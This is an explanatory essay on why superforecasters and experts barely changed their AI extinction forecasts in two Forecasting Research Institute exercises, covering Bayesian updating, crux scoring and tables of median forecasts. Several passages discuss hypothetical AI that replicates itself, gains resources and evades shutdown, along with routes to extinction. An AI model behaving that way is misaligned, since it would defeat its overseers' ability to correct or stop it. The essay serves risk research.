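# Why experts and forecasters barely update after structured exchange on AI risk

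## The question, the two groups and what an update is

In a structured exchange, people give probability forecasts, read and answer each other's reasons, and then forecast again. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make and score forecasts, has run two such exchanges on the chance that artificial intelligence destroys humanity. In 2022, its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) took 169 people through four months of discussion and offered money for persuading others. In 2023, FRI paid 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI to spend eight weeks looking for the source of their disagreement. FRI called this second project an adversarial collaboration, a format in which opponents work together under moderators and try to agree on what evidence would change their minds.

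Neither exchange brought the sides together. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side in the tournament "materially moved the other's views". For the 2023 project, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the skeptical group's median forecast of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Some of this small movement was not caused by the discussion. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts attributed the change to new attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public.

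The gap is strange because the participants were careful people who had spent weeks on the same question, often with the same reading material. The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that ideal reasoners who start from the same probabilities cannot keep disagreeing once their current probabilities are common knowledge. The participants knew each other's probabilities and still disagreed, by a factor of more than a hundred in the 2023 project.

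### Superforecasters and domain experts

A superforecaster is a generalist with a proven record of accuracy on short-range forecasting questions. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who co-wrote both FRI studies, pioneered the research behind the label. A domain expert is someone the organisers chose for their knowledge of the subject, regardless of their forecasting record. The XPT's experts included published AI researchers from companies and universities, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and think-tank researchers who study existential risk in general.

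FRI built the tournament around two groups that each had something the other lacked. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) describes them as having "distinctive claims to knowledge" about the future. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes the hope that the two groups would combine the experts' knowledge with the forecasters' skill at prediction and converge on good estimates. This reasoning doesn't settle which group should update. The superforecasters should raise their risk estimates if the experts know of dangers that a generalist has never considered, but the experts should lower theirs if, as some readers of the XPT results suspected, they have spent too long talking to people who share their worldview.

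Superforecasters have shown their skill mostly on geopolitical questions that resolve within two years; in one long-running competition, the average question stayed open for 214 days. In a podcast interview, Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *#200*, FRI's research director Ezra Karger adds that most of what researchers know about eliciting forecasts comes from questions whose true answer lies between 20% and 80%. Extinction by 2100 is far outside both ranges. The XPT's first results also gave neither group a reason to defer to the other. When 38 of its short-range questions had resolved, Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reported nearly identical accuracy for superforecasters and for experts in their own fields, and no correlation between accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

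For the 2023 project, FRI instead chose participants for their views on AI, so "skeptical" and "concerned" do not correspond exactly to "superforecaster" and "expert". The eleven skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI. FRI expected their estimates to be above 10%, and several of them also had strong forecasting records. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, made the first recommendations for this group.

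"Skeptical" is also a relative term. One member of that group told the others, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

### Catastrophe, extinction and existential catastrophe

A "probability of doom" quoted from these studies may refer to any of several outcomes. In the XPT, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humans within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 humans were left.

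The central question in the 2023 project was about existential catastrophe, which Rosenberg and colleagues define as human extinction or "unrecoverable collapse". Collapse means a period of at least a million years, beginning before 2100, in which either world output stays below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars) or the population stays below one million.

Other writers define the same phrase more broadly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, as the review *Extinction of the human species* gives it, includes the permanent and drastic destruction of the potential for desirable future development, so some lasting dystopias count even if billions of people survive. Toby Ord, whose 10% estimate for AI often appears next to FRI's numbers, uses a similarly broad definition and a horizon of 2120. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, rejects the simplest definition, which counts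 only human extinction.

The choice of outcome changes both the size of the risk and the size of the disagreement. The table gives median forecasts for outcomes caused by AI by 2100. The XPT rows come from Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI results with FRI.

| Outcome | Study | More worried group | Less worried group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humans die within five years | XPT | 12% (AI experts) | 2.13% (superforecasters) | about 6 |
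| Fewer than 5,000 humans left | XPT | 3% (AI experts) | 0.38% (superforecasters) | about 8 |
| More than 60% of humans die within five years | 2023 | 32% (concerned) | 1% (skeptical) | 32 |
| Existential catastrophe, final forecasts | 2023 | 20% (concerned) | 0.12% (skeptical) | about 167 |

In 2023 the two groups, 22 people in all, gave forecasts that differed 32-fold on one outcome and about 167-fold on another. Many skeptics could imagine AI killing a great many people but thought it would be very hard for it to kill nearly everyone or keep the survivors from ever recovering. The XPT experts' 3% and the concerned group's 20% come from different people answering different questions, so the difference is not evidence that experts grew more worried within a year.

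These figures are easy to mix up. In his interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger recalled the XPT figures for AI extinction as 6% and 1%. Those are the medians for extinction from all causes; the AI figures are 3% and 0.38%. 80,000 Hours' newsletter summary of the interview, *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, lists XPT medians and results from the 2023 project together, as if the same two groups had given both.

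### How much evidence a change of mind requires

An update is a change in a person's stated probability after new evidence or argument. The probability before the evidence is the prior, and the probability after it is the posterior. Bayes' rule gives the relation between them, and it is simplest in terms of odds. A probability *p* corresponds to odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), so 20% is 0.20/0.80, or 0.25, which a gambler would call one to four. The rule is then

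posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence. It is the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 should raise a person's probability for the claim, a ratio below 1 should lower it, and a ratio of 1 should leave it unchanged.

At the end of the 2023 project, the median skeptic's probability of an existential catastrophe was 0.12%, or odds of about 0.0012. With that as a prior, reaching the concerned group's median of 20%, or odds of 0.25, would take evidence about 208 times more probable if a catastrophe is coming than if it is not (0.25/0.0012 ≈ 208).

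A ratio of 208 requires very strong evidence. A sign that had an even chance of appearing in a world headed for catastrophe would have to appear in only about one in 400 of the worlds that are not. Weaker evidence can add up, because the ratios of independent pieces multiply, so about eight pieces that each doubled the odds would be enough. But the usual arguments about AI risk are not independent. Someone who doubts that AI systems will develop dangerous goals will discount every argument that relies on such goals, so eight arguments may count for only two or three independent ones. A concerned participant who came down from 20% to 0.12% would need equally strong evidence in the other direction, about 208 times more probable if no catastrophe is coming.

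People in a discussion can get evidence from each other without running an experiment. One person may know of a result that the other had not read about. Arguments can also count as evidence. An ideal Bayesian would already have drawn every conclusion that follows from what they know, but real people have not, so a good argument can show them a consequence they had missed. The other person's opinion is evidence too. If informed and careful people tend to reach 20% when the danger is real and tend not to when it isn't, then meeting one who is at 20% should raise a skeptic's estimate. If the skeptic thinks that this community would have arrived at 20% either way, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the skeptic can keep roughly the same estimate without violating Bayes' rule. A concerned participant can discount the skeptics' low numbers in the same way, perhaps as the habit of people who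 are nearly always right when they predict no change. So Bayes' rule alone can't show that anyone is being stubborn. We would also need to know how informative each side's opinion is, which is hard to settle from inside the discussion.

CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* objects to treating a belief about AI risk as a single probability, because it argues that the uncertainty comes mainly from ignorance rather than randomness. In its example, one side of a die is known to have a star and three more might have one. The confidence that a star will come up is then 1/6, but the chance could be as high as 4/6. A participant might learn something that narrows such a range and still report the same number, and a study that records only the number would show no update. That may well have happened in some cases, but it doesn't explain how one group ended up at 0.12% and the other at 20%.

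### Five explanations and what each predicts

There are several explanations for why experts and forecasters barely updated, and more than one may be true. They differ in what else we should expect to find if they are true.

- The two sides may have started from different priors, with no evidence within reach that could settle the matter. Participants should then understand each other well and agree on many near-term forecasts, yet fail to find any near-term question whose answer would close much of the gap. More hours of talk should not help, though events in the world might.
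- People may weigh arguments so as to keep their standing in a group whose members share a belief. Community membership should then track forecasts better than knowledge of the subject does, and the same argument should work better from a friend than from an opponent.
- The rewards for getting the number right may have been too weak, since nobody can collect on a correct forecast of extinction. Views should then be more extreme and more rigid on distant questions than on those that resolve soon, and better incentives should loosen them. Karger and colleagues lean towards a version of this, in which people look for confirming evidence as the risk of embarrassing feedback recedes.
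- There may have been too little time. If so, the people who put in more hours should have moved more, and a longer or more focused exchange should produce more agreement.
- The arguments may not have got across. Alexander suspected as much of the XPT, where he thought many participants were meeting the case for AI extinction for the first time, in the middle of a dozen other questions. In that event people should do badly when asked to restate the other side's case, and those who can restate it should have moved further.

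Rosenberg and colleagues combine the last two into one hypothesis about poor engagement. It is better to keep them separate, because a person can spend eighty hours on a subject without understanding the point, or understand it in the first hour and remain unconvinced.

Group identity is the hardest of the five to isolate. Rosenberg and colleagues found that participants in both groups said they would change their minds if their peers did. That could be loyalty, but it could also be sensible inference, since a trusted colleague who changes position has probably learned something. The researchers thought inference was more likely, but their data could not separate the two.

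Survival to 2100 would be only weak evidence about which of the XPT's two groups was right, as Astral Codex Ten points out. The median superforecaster gave a 99.62% chance that AI would not have caused extinction by then, and the median AI expert gave 97%. Survival would therefore favour the superforecasters' number by a likelihood ratio of about 1.03. In the 2023 groups, the skeptics gave a 99.88% chance of no existential catastrophe and the other group gave 80%, so the absence of one would favour the skeptics by about 1.25. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence, but few people, if any, would be left to update on it.

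## The 2022 tournament: four months of argument and little movement

In the summer of 2021, Philip Tetlock and Ezra Karger applied for a grant to run the XPT. Toby Ord had recently published *The Precipice*, with its table of his personal estimates of the risks to humanity, and some people were claiming to have foreseen the COVID-19 pandemic. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he and Tetlock could find no systematic survey of what a large group of people thought about such risks. Most of the existing numbers came from individual authors, and "AI risk" could mean anything from annoyance to extinction. FRI therefore spent about six months writing detailed definitions, so that any disagreement between participants would be about the same event.

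The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, 32 of them experts on AI. Hadshar's post reverses the two group sizes, but its own table counts 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, which is impossible if there were only 80. FRI had two analysts review applicants' publications and work history to decide who counted as an expert, with a third to settle disagreements.

### The four stages

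The tournament ran from June to October 2022. At every stage participants gave both a forecast and a written explanation of it.

1. Participants forecast alone, before seeing what anyone else in the tournament had said.
2. They joined teams of their own kind, discussed the questions and revised their forecasts. Superforecasters worked with superforecasters, and experts worked with experts from all the fields in the tournament, so an AI specialist might be arguing with people who studied nuclear war or pandemics.
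3. FRI combined the teams, so that superforecasters and experts now worked together, and asked everyone to revise again.
4. Each team looked at the forecasts of the other teams, and its members could update a last time if they had learned something new.

Each team also wrote up the main arguments its members had made for higher and lower numbers. In all, participants produced more than five million words.

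Everyone forecast the main risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each person also got a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions, such as the cost of the largest AI training run or the state of democracy. FRI paid for accuracy on questions that would resolve soon, for explanations that other people found persuasive, and for correct guesses about others' forecasts.

This design left less room for argument about AI than one might expect from four months and five million words. A participant quoted by Astral Codex Ten thought that efforts to persuade were spread too thinly over 59 questions. Another, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, remembered a team of about a dozen people. If that was typical, mixed teams would have averaged about two AI experts.

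### What the groups forecast about AI

The table gives the final medians from Hadshar. About 30 AI experts and 88 superforecasters answered each question.

| Outcome caused by AI | By year | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 |
| | 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | about 7 |
| | 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | about 6 |
| Extinction | 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
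| | 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | about 37 |
| | 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | about 8 |

The gap between the groups is widest for 2100 in percentage points and for 2030 in relative terms. The superforecasters also expect the risk to come later, with over nine-tenths of their median extinction risk for the century falling after 2050, compared with a little under two-thirds of the experts'.

Both groups expected AI to become very capable. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the experts expected advanced AI, defined by a long list of abilities, to arrive in 2046 and the superforecasters expected it in 2060. They were about as far apart on when an AI system would have written three *New York Times* bestsellers (2038 and 2050). But the experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave a 2% to 3% chance.

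The written arguments were often about what would happen once such systems existed. In Hadshar's summary, participants with low forecasts argued that killing everyone would be logistically difficult, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI system would have little reason to make the effort to find them. They also expected regulation to work and people to keep AI away from critical systems. Participants with high forecasts answered that there are many possible routes to extinction, including engineered diseases, and that an AI system might need to succeed only once. They thought people would hand over critical systems to AI because doing so would be much more efficient.

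A survey after the tournament gives some idea of how much of the gap comes from timing. Participants were asked to assume that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can cheaply replace all human labour, arrives by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times as high, so most of the relative disagreement must have been about what people and machines would do after the technology arrived.

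The experts didn't give high numbers for every risk. Both groups put the chance of extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%. For extinction from nuclear war by 2100, nuclear experts said about 0.5% and superforecasters about 0.07%, a sevenfold difference. FRI says the groups were closest on nuclear war and furthest apart on AI, but it is measuring the gap in percentage points. In relative terms, they disagreed about extinction nearly as much for nuclear war as for AI.

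### How far anyone moved

Participants did not converge as FRI had hoped on the questions where they had initially disagreed most. Morris, who set out the institute's plans for further research after the tournament, reports that they disagreed about extinction from AI by 2100 nearly as much at the end as at the start.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that few individuals changed their minds, even among the most active participants. The gap between the two medians therefore didn't stay stable because large individual shifts cancelled out within each group. The lack of movement among active participants also makes it harder to attribute the result to people who signed up and then did very little.

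Closing the gap would not have required a large Bayesian update. A superforecaster at 0.38% would have needed a likelihood ratio of about eight to reach the experts' 3%. If both sides had instead moved toward each other on equally strong evidence, each would have needed a ratio of just under three, and both would have ended near 1.1%. Even the factor of eight is far smaller than the factor of 208 that separated the 2023 groups. A superforecaster could have updated this much by treating the experts' opinion as moderately informative, without accepting any particular argument about AI.

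FRI's surveys give one hint of movement in the other direction. Before and after the tournament, they asked participants how they would divide $50 billion among the risks if nobody were yet spending anything on them. Hadshar reports that both groups gave AI the largest share beforehand, but that the superforecasters gave more to nuclear risk afterwards. Some of this shift may be due to who answered the second survey. If the change is real, four months with the experts made AI a slightly lower priority for the superforecasters, although they still put AI first when asked where to spend an extra $10,000.

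There is less evidence on other subjects. The tournament had no questions about catastrophe or extinction from engineered or natural pathogens, because its funders worried that the discussion might spread dangerous information. FRI asked about those risks only once, in the survey afterwards, so there are no earlier forecasts to compare. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that too few people had given both an early and a late forecast on the short-range questions for FRI to measure convergence. He called this a flaw of the project. As a result, nobody can check whether the people who held firm on 2100 were willing to move on questions about 2024. That would have helped show whether they resist updating in general or only on remote questions.

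FRI also put all participants through the same four stages, with no comparison group that kept forecasting alone for four months. There is therefore no way to tell how much of the small movement in forecasts came from discussion and how much from further thought or the news. People forecasting alone might have moved just as far, or further.

### Sampling and statistics

FRI first published its results as a working paper of more than 700 pages. Two anonymous reviewers assessed it for The Unjournal, which publishes open evaluations of research, in *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024). One of their main requests was for more statistical metrics and inference, meaning a fuller account of how much the results might differ in another sample.

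After the journal version came out, The Unjournal had the language model Claude compare it with the working paper and the reviews. In a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, The Unjournal reported Claude's assessment that some revisions might reflect the reviewers' comments, but that the journal version had not added the statistical inference requested. The Unjournal noted that the reviewers or Claude could be wrong, or that the changes might not have been warranted, and invited the authors to respond. This is weak evidence about how the authors treated the reviews, but the request for more statistical inference is reasonable, as simple arithmetic shows.

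Only 29 AI experts answered the extinction question, so their median is the fifteenth-highest answer. A standard 95% confidence interval for that median runs from the ninth-lowest answer to the ninth-highest. People also tend to round their answers to numbers such as 1%, 2% or 5%, so one or two changes of mind near the middle could shift the median from 2% to 3%, while larger changes at the edges would not move it. Small differences in the median between stages therefore mean very little for this group. A better test is whether individuals' answers moved toward the other side between stages, because measuring each person's change removes the large initial differences between people.

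Even a narrow interval around the median would show only how precisely FRI had measured the group's middle opinion, not how unsure each forecaster was or whether that opinion was right.

FRI warns in its report that the experts who signed up cannot be assumed to be representative of their fields. One reader of the announcement suggested that an expert willing to spend months on such an unusual task is probably also more open to unusual ideas, including the idea that AI could end humanity. Superforecasters needed less of this openness to take part, since they were already used to forecasting tournaments. The gap between the two groups could therefore be larger than the gap between typical experts and typical forecasters. This selection effect does less to explain why the gap persisted, unless the experts who volunteered were also unusually settled in their views.

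### The search for confirming evidence

In the journal version, Karger and colleagues write that the stalemate would be puzzling if participants were Bayesians "methodically sifting through elusive clues about distant futures". It is less puzzling if they were boundedly rational, meaning that they had limited time and attention and took shortcuts. On this account, people look for evidence that supports what they already believe. The prospect of being shown wrong in public normally restrains them, but it restrains them less when the answer is further away. A forecaster may soon have to explain a wild forecast about next year, but will not have to explain one about 2100.

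The lack of movement is more puzzling if the arguments were new to participants. Bayes' rule implies that new information will usually move a forecast somewhat, though forecasters shouldn't expect to move in a particular direction, because someone who expects to be persuaded should already have changed their forecast. A superforecaster who had read *The Precipice* before the tournament already knew Ord's 10% estimate for AI, and may have heard little in four months that changed the picture. Astral Codex Ten suspects that many participants were meeting the arguments for the first time, and their lack of movement would be harder to square with Bayes' rule.

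Karger and colleagues support their explanation with two findings about the participants most convinced of AI risk. These participants made particularly extreme forecasts on long-range questions but not on short-range ones, and they overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. One would expect both findings if people look for confirmation when nobody can correct them. Someone who reads mostly supportive arguments could easily think the conclusion is widely shared.

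But the first finding also fits the view that the danger lies far off. Someone who believes AI will become dangerous only when it is much more capable than anything expected by 2030 has no reason to give unusual answers about near-term benchmarks or training costs. FRI's report, as quoted by Astral Codex Ten, found little or no difference between the groups' forecasts of AI's 2030 scores on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Morris takes the agreement on short-range questions as a sign that at least some of those questions were poor predictors of existential risk. If so, ordinary answers to them do not show that the same people were careless in their forecasts for 2100.

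Differences in the amount of data could produce the same pattern. Suppose two people estimate how often some disaster happens, one starting with a guess of 1% a year and the other with 10%, and each gives that guess as much weight as ten years of records. If they then see a thousand years of records containing 20 disasters, a Bayesian calculation takes them to 1.99% and 2.08%. If there are no records, they stay at 1% and 10%, even though neither has looked for confirmation. Short-range questions in the tournament often had a recent trend to extrapolate, and the groups agreed closely on global warming and asteroids, where the data are good. There is no record of extinction by AI, so estimates of it depend much more on people's starting assumptions. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and biological risks, which suggests that some of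 those assumptions concerned how fragile the world is in general.

If remote questions free people to take extreme positions, the gap between the groups should grow with the time horizon. Whether it does depends on the scale. For extinction from AI, the gap grows from 0.02 percentage points in 2030 to 2.6 in 2100, but the ratio between the groups' forecasts falls from 200 to about 8. In the survey that assumed artificial general intelligence by 2070, moving the date from 2100 to 2200 raised the superforecasters' estimate from 1% to 3% and the experts' from 6% to 7%, which narrows the gap on either scale. This is only a rough check on the paper's claim, because the claim concerns the most worried participants rather than the median AI expert, and only 23 AI experts answered those survey questions.

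The overestimates of other people's forecasts are better evidence of a bias, but they also have an innocent explanation. Someone who knows little about what others think can reasonably treat their own conclusion as a clue, since people who have seen similar evidence may have reached similar views. Familiarity may also have affected the predictions. Superforecasters predicted other participants' forecasts better than experts did, but Hadshar reports that this came from their accuracy about fellow superforecasters, a fairly small community whose members have long discussed forecasts with each other. The two groups predicted the experts' forecasts about equally well. The innocent explanation is weaker late in the tournament, when participants had worked in mixed teams and seen other teams' numbers. An overestimate that persisted until then would look much more like a failure to take in unwelcome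 information.

Both findings concern people with high estimates, but the superforecasters barely changed their forecasts either. If a search for confirming evidence explains why, the least worried participants should show matching signs, such as guessing too low when predicting other people's forecasts. The superforecasters were good at predicting each other's forecasts, which is, if anything, evidence against that explanation. They may have had a different reason for not updating, such as a general rule that dramatic predictions about new technology usually fail.

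The tournament was not designed to distinguish between these possibilities. Testing the authors' mechanism directly would mean changing the risk of embarrassment while keeping the question the same, for example by telling half the participants that a panel would publicly review their reasoning in a year. Morris reports that FRI instead worried that some quirk of the format had caused the stalemate, and began developing stricter adversarial collaborations, in which each side would have to show it understood the other's main arguments before answering them.

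## The 2023 adversarial collaboration: a search for the source of the disagreement

In the XPT, participants had to divide their attention among dozens of questions. FRI's follow-up, which ran from 1 April to 31 May 2023, dealt only with AI. FRI asked the two sides to work together to find cruxes, which here meant questions whose answers should change a person's view of whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI wanted cruxes that would have an answer by 2030. If the two sides disagreed mainly because they expected different things from the next few years, the search should reveal that.

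### Eight weeks of reading, writing and calls

The eleven skeptical participants began with background reading, chiefly *Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky. The two groups then held most of their discussion on an online forum, where moderators opened threads on points of disagreement and stepped in when the tone became combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with one member of the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and tried to find cruxes. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these calls. Most of the skeptics also attended three question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency.

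FRI paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week. The median skeptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Some of the difference comes from the skeptics' extra reading and question sessions, but they also chose to spend longer on their forecasts.

Participants and staff produced about 250 ideas for cruxes. FRI turned 33 of them into questions for "flash" forecasts, which took people about ten minutes each. It also wrote four fuller questions, each meant to take about an hour.

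*Risk Analysis* later published a peer-reviewed account of the project by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025), *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. Its subtitle refers to the "limits" of adversarial collaboration, where the 2024 report had "potential and pitfalls". Peer review didn't change the sample size, and with eleven people in a group, one person can determine the median.

### Who changed their forecasts

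The concerned group's median fell because the participant in the middle moved from 25% to 20%, explaining that others had reacted to AI risk more seriously in recent months than the participant had expected. The slight rise in the skeptics' median likewise matches one participant's move from 0.10% to 0.12%. This participant had become less sure how AI would develop and thought people might come to depend on it too much to restrict it.

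Rosenberg and colleagues list every participant's first and last forecast. Six concerned participants lowered theirs and none raised them. Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, one made no change and one corrected a typing error. The skeptics' median rose but their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, so there is little basis for saying that the skeptics as a group grew more worried.

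Many participants gave reasons for changing their forecasts that had little to do with the other side's arguments. Three credited the new attention to AI risk, including the participant with the largest drop in the concerned group, from 60% to 30%. But the exchange had some effect. One concerned participant went from 65% to 55%, partly because the forum discussions had made them take more seriously a future in which AI takes control and people survive for a time. A skeptic who had earlier cut their forecast doubled it after noticing that most people's forecasts were higher.

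Another skeptic thought there was about a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, and that any change would almost certainly be upward. They took this as a sign that their forecast was already too low and multiplied it by ten. They later multiplied it by ten again, with "frankly very little in the way of logic". The two changes raised their forecast from one in a hundred million to one in a million but did not affect the group's median.

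### How FRI scored a crux

A crux is useful to a forecaster if they are unsure of the answer and the answer would change their mind. FRI combined these two requirements in a measure called value of information. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary forecaster, Alice.

1. Alice gives a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100. She gives a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. If that happens, she will raise her 20% to 28%.
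2. These three numbers determine a fourth. Her present forecast has to be the weighted average of her two possible future forecasts, so 0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × *x* = 20%, and *x* is 15.7%. This is where she will end up if AI doesn't show the behaviour.
3. The next step is to measure how far each answer would move her. For a move from *p* to *q*, FRI uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)). It gives the improvement that Alice, once she is at *q*, would expect in her logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. With logarithms to base 10, the move from 20% to 28% comes to 0.00797 and the move to 15.7% comes to 0.00267.
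4. Weighting these by her own probabilities gives 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267, or about 0.0045. This is the value of information.
5. The number means little alone, so FRI compares it with the value of the best possible question, which would tell Alice for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. For someone at 20% that is worth 0.217. Her crux is worth about 2% as much.

FRI used logarithms because many skeptics gave tiny probabilities. It thought that a change from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%.

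A second measure, value of discrimination, is the gap between two people's current forecasts minus the gap they should expect once they know the answer to the crux. FRI measures the gap by adding the divergences between the two forecasts in each direction. This sum equals the difference between their probabilities multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio of their odds, so it reflects both the absolute and the relative size of the disagreement. The two people usually differ on how likely the crux event is, so FRI uses the geometric mean of their odds for it. The result is positive if their forecasts should end up closer together and negative if they should end up further apart.

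The participants' forecasts and the code for these calculations are public in the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* repository, so anyone can check the rankings or try other measures.

### The best crux and why it closed so little

The most successful crux for bringing people together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can replicate themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. FRI compared every skeptic with every concerned participant, and for 49 of the 121 pairs, one of the two versions of this question was the best crux available.

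Rosenberg and colleagues work through the pair with the median result, a skeptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%, who were 22.7 percentage points apart. The skeptic gave METR's finding a 15% chance and would barely change their forecast either way. The concerned participant gave it a 31.5% chance and would raise their forecast to 30.5% if it happened and lower it to 19.4% if it didn't. The finding would widen the gap to about 30 points, and its absence would narrow it to about 19. Using the pooled 22% probability of the finding, the expected gap is about 21.7 points, one point less than before. On FRI's logarithmic scale, the reduction is 5.35%.

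Resolving one of the best cruxes found in two months of searching should therefore narrow the disagreement by about a twentieth, mainly because the concerned side would worry less if the capabilities did not appear.

Part of the reason is that a present forecast has to equal the average of possible future ones. A skeptic at 0.1% therefore can't give more than a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%, or more than a 0.5% chance of ever reaching 20%. Two people who agree on how likely a crux event is also can't expect that learning whether it happens will narrow the gap in percentage points between them. Any expected narrowing has to come from disagreement about how likely the crux is, with each expecting the outcome to surprise the other. In the METR example, the gap shrinks only because the pooled estimate of 22% is lower than the concerned participant's 31.5%.

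A question could therefore close most of the gap only if the two sides expected different answers and agreed on what each answer would mean. Rosenberg and colleagues give a hypothetical example. One person puts the risk of extinction at 1% and another at 40%, but both would move to 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and to below 1% if it didn't. They disagree only about how likely that growth is, which the first puts at 1% and the second at 44%. Learning whether it happened would remove 99% of their disagreement.

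The researchers doubt that real people who disagree strongly have such a question available, because if they did, they would already disagree less. This argument is plausible but not conclusive, since two people could have overlooked the one forecast on which everything else depended. But the conditional forecasts in the table, which are all group medians for events by 2030, make such an oversight look unlikely here. Each number is a separate median, so the figures in a row may not fit together exactly.

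| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event (concerned / skeptical) | Concerned group's risk forecast if yes / if no | Skeptical group's risk forecast if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% |
| AI causes two disasters, the second larger than the first | 5% / 0.25% | 17% / 23.4% | 1.3% / 0.1% |
| Two major powers fight a declared war for a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 18.9% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
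| Experts accept a theoretical solution to AI alignment | 5% / 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% / 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

(Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.)

The groups expected different things by 2030, but most of their disagreement would remain whatever the answer to any question on the list. The median concerned participant thought METR's finding 25 times as likely as the median skeptic did. Even if AI had killed at least 100,000 people or done $10 billion of damage, after a smaller disaster within the previous three years, the median skeptic would still put the risk of existential catastrophe at only 1.3%.

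Participants sometimes disagreed about whether an answer should raise or lower their estimate of the risk. FRI asked about one event with a later deadline, whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. The concerned group's median forecast was 43% and the skeptics' was 2%, with no overlap between the groups. Ten participants said such growth would raise their estimate of the risk, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Both groups were split on this. One concerned participant reasoned that growth on this scale requires very powerful AI, which is dangerous. Another reasoned that growth under human control would show that people had learned to control powerful AI. For the median pair, learning the answer would increase the disagreement by about 5%.

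The 5% figure for the METR crux may not be reliable. In the ten-minute version of the question about escalating disasters, the median concerned participant would have raised their forecast to 37% if the disasters happened. In the hour-long version the figure was 17%, below the group's starting forecast, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. People may also be poor judges of what will change their minds. Concerned participants mostly expected new policies to change their forecasts little, yet several lowered their forecasts that spring because policymakers had begun to take notice. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement found some of the questions confusingly worded, and thought one of the criteria for METR's finding was much harder to meet than the others.

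FRI also asked about each crux separately, so the forecasts don't measure the combined effect of several alarming answers, which might move a skeptic much further than any one of them. The 2030 deadline is also early for people who think any danger would come late in the century.

### Where the groups agreed, and for how long

At a participant's suggestion, FRI also surveyed both groups about the longer-term future, on which they agreed more. The survey defined powerful AI as AI that outperforms people at the cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that someone would develop it by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

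The groups differed on when AI might do severe harm, but they were also fairly close on the chance that it would do so at some point in the next thousand years. In the survey, severe harm meant extinction, the loss of more than half the population, or a fall in typical well-being to below 4 on a 10-point scale. The median skeptic gave a 30% chance that at least one of these would happen because of AI, compared with 40% for the concerned group.

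| Period in which AI first causes severe harm | Concerned median | Skeptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not within 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

Rosenberg and colleagues see this as substantial evidence that the disagreement shrinks when the question covers a longer period and more kinds of harm. It does, but partly because different harms are counted together. For the years before 2100, the survey also asked about each outcome separately. Extinction makes up about two-thirds of the sum of the concerned group's medians and less than a hundredth of the skeptics'. Most of the skeptics' total comes from futures in which people survive but live badly. FRI did not break down the later periods this way, so the skeptics' 20% for the centuries after 2200 may not refer to the outcome that worries the concerned group.

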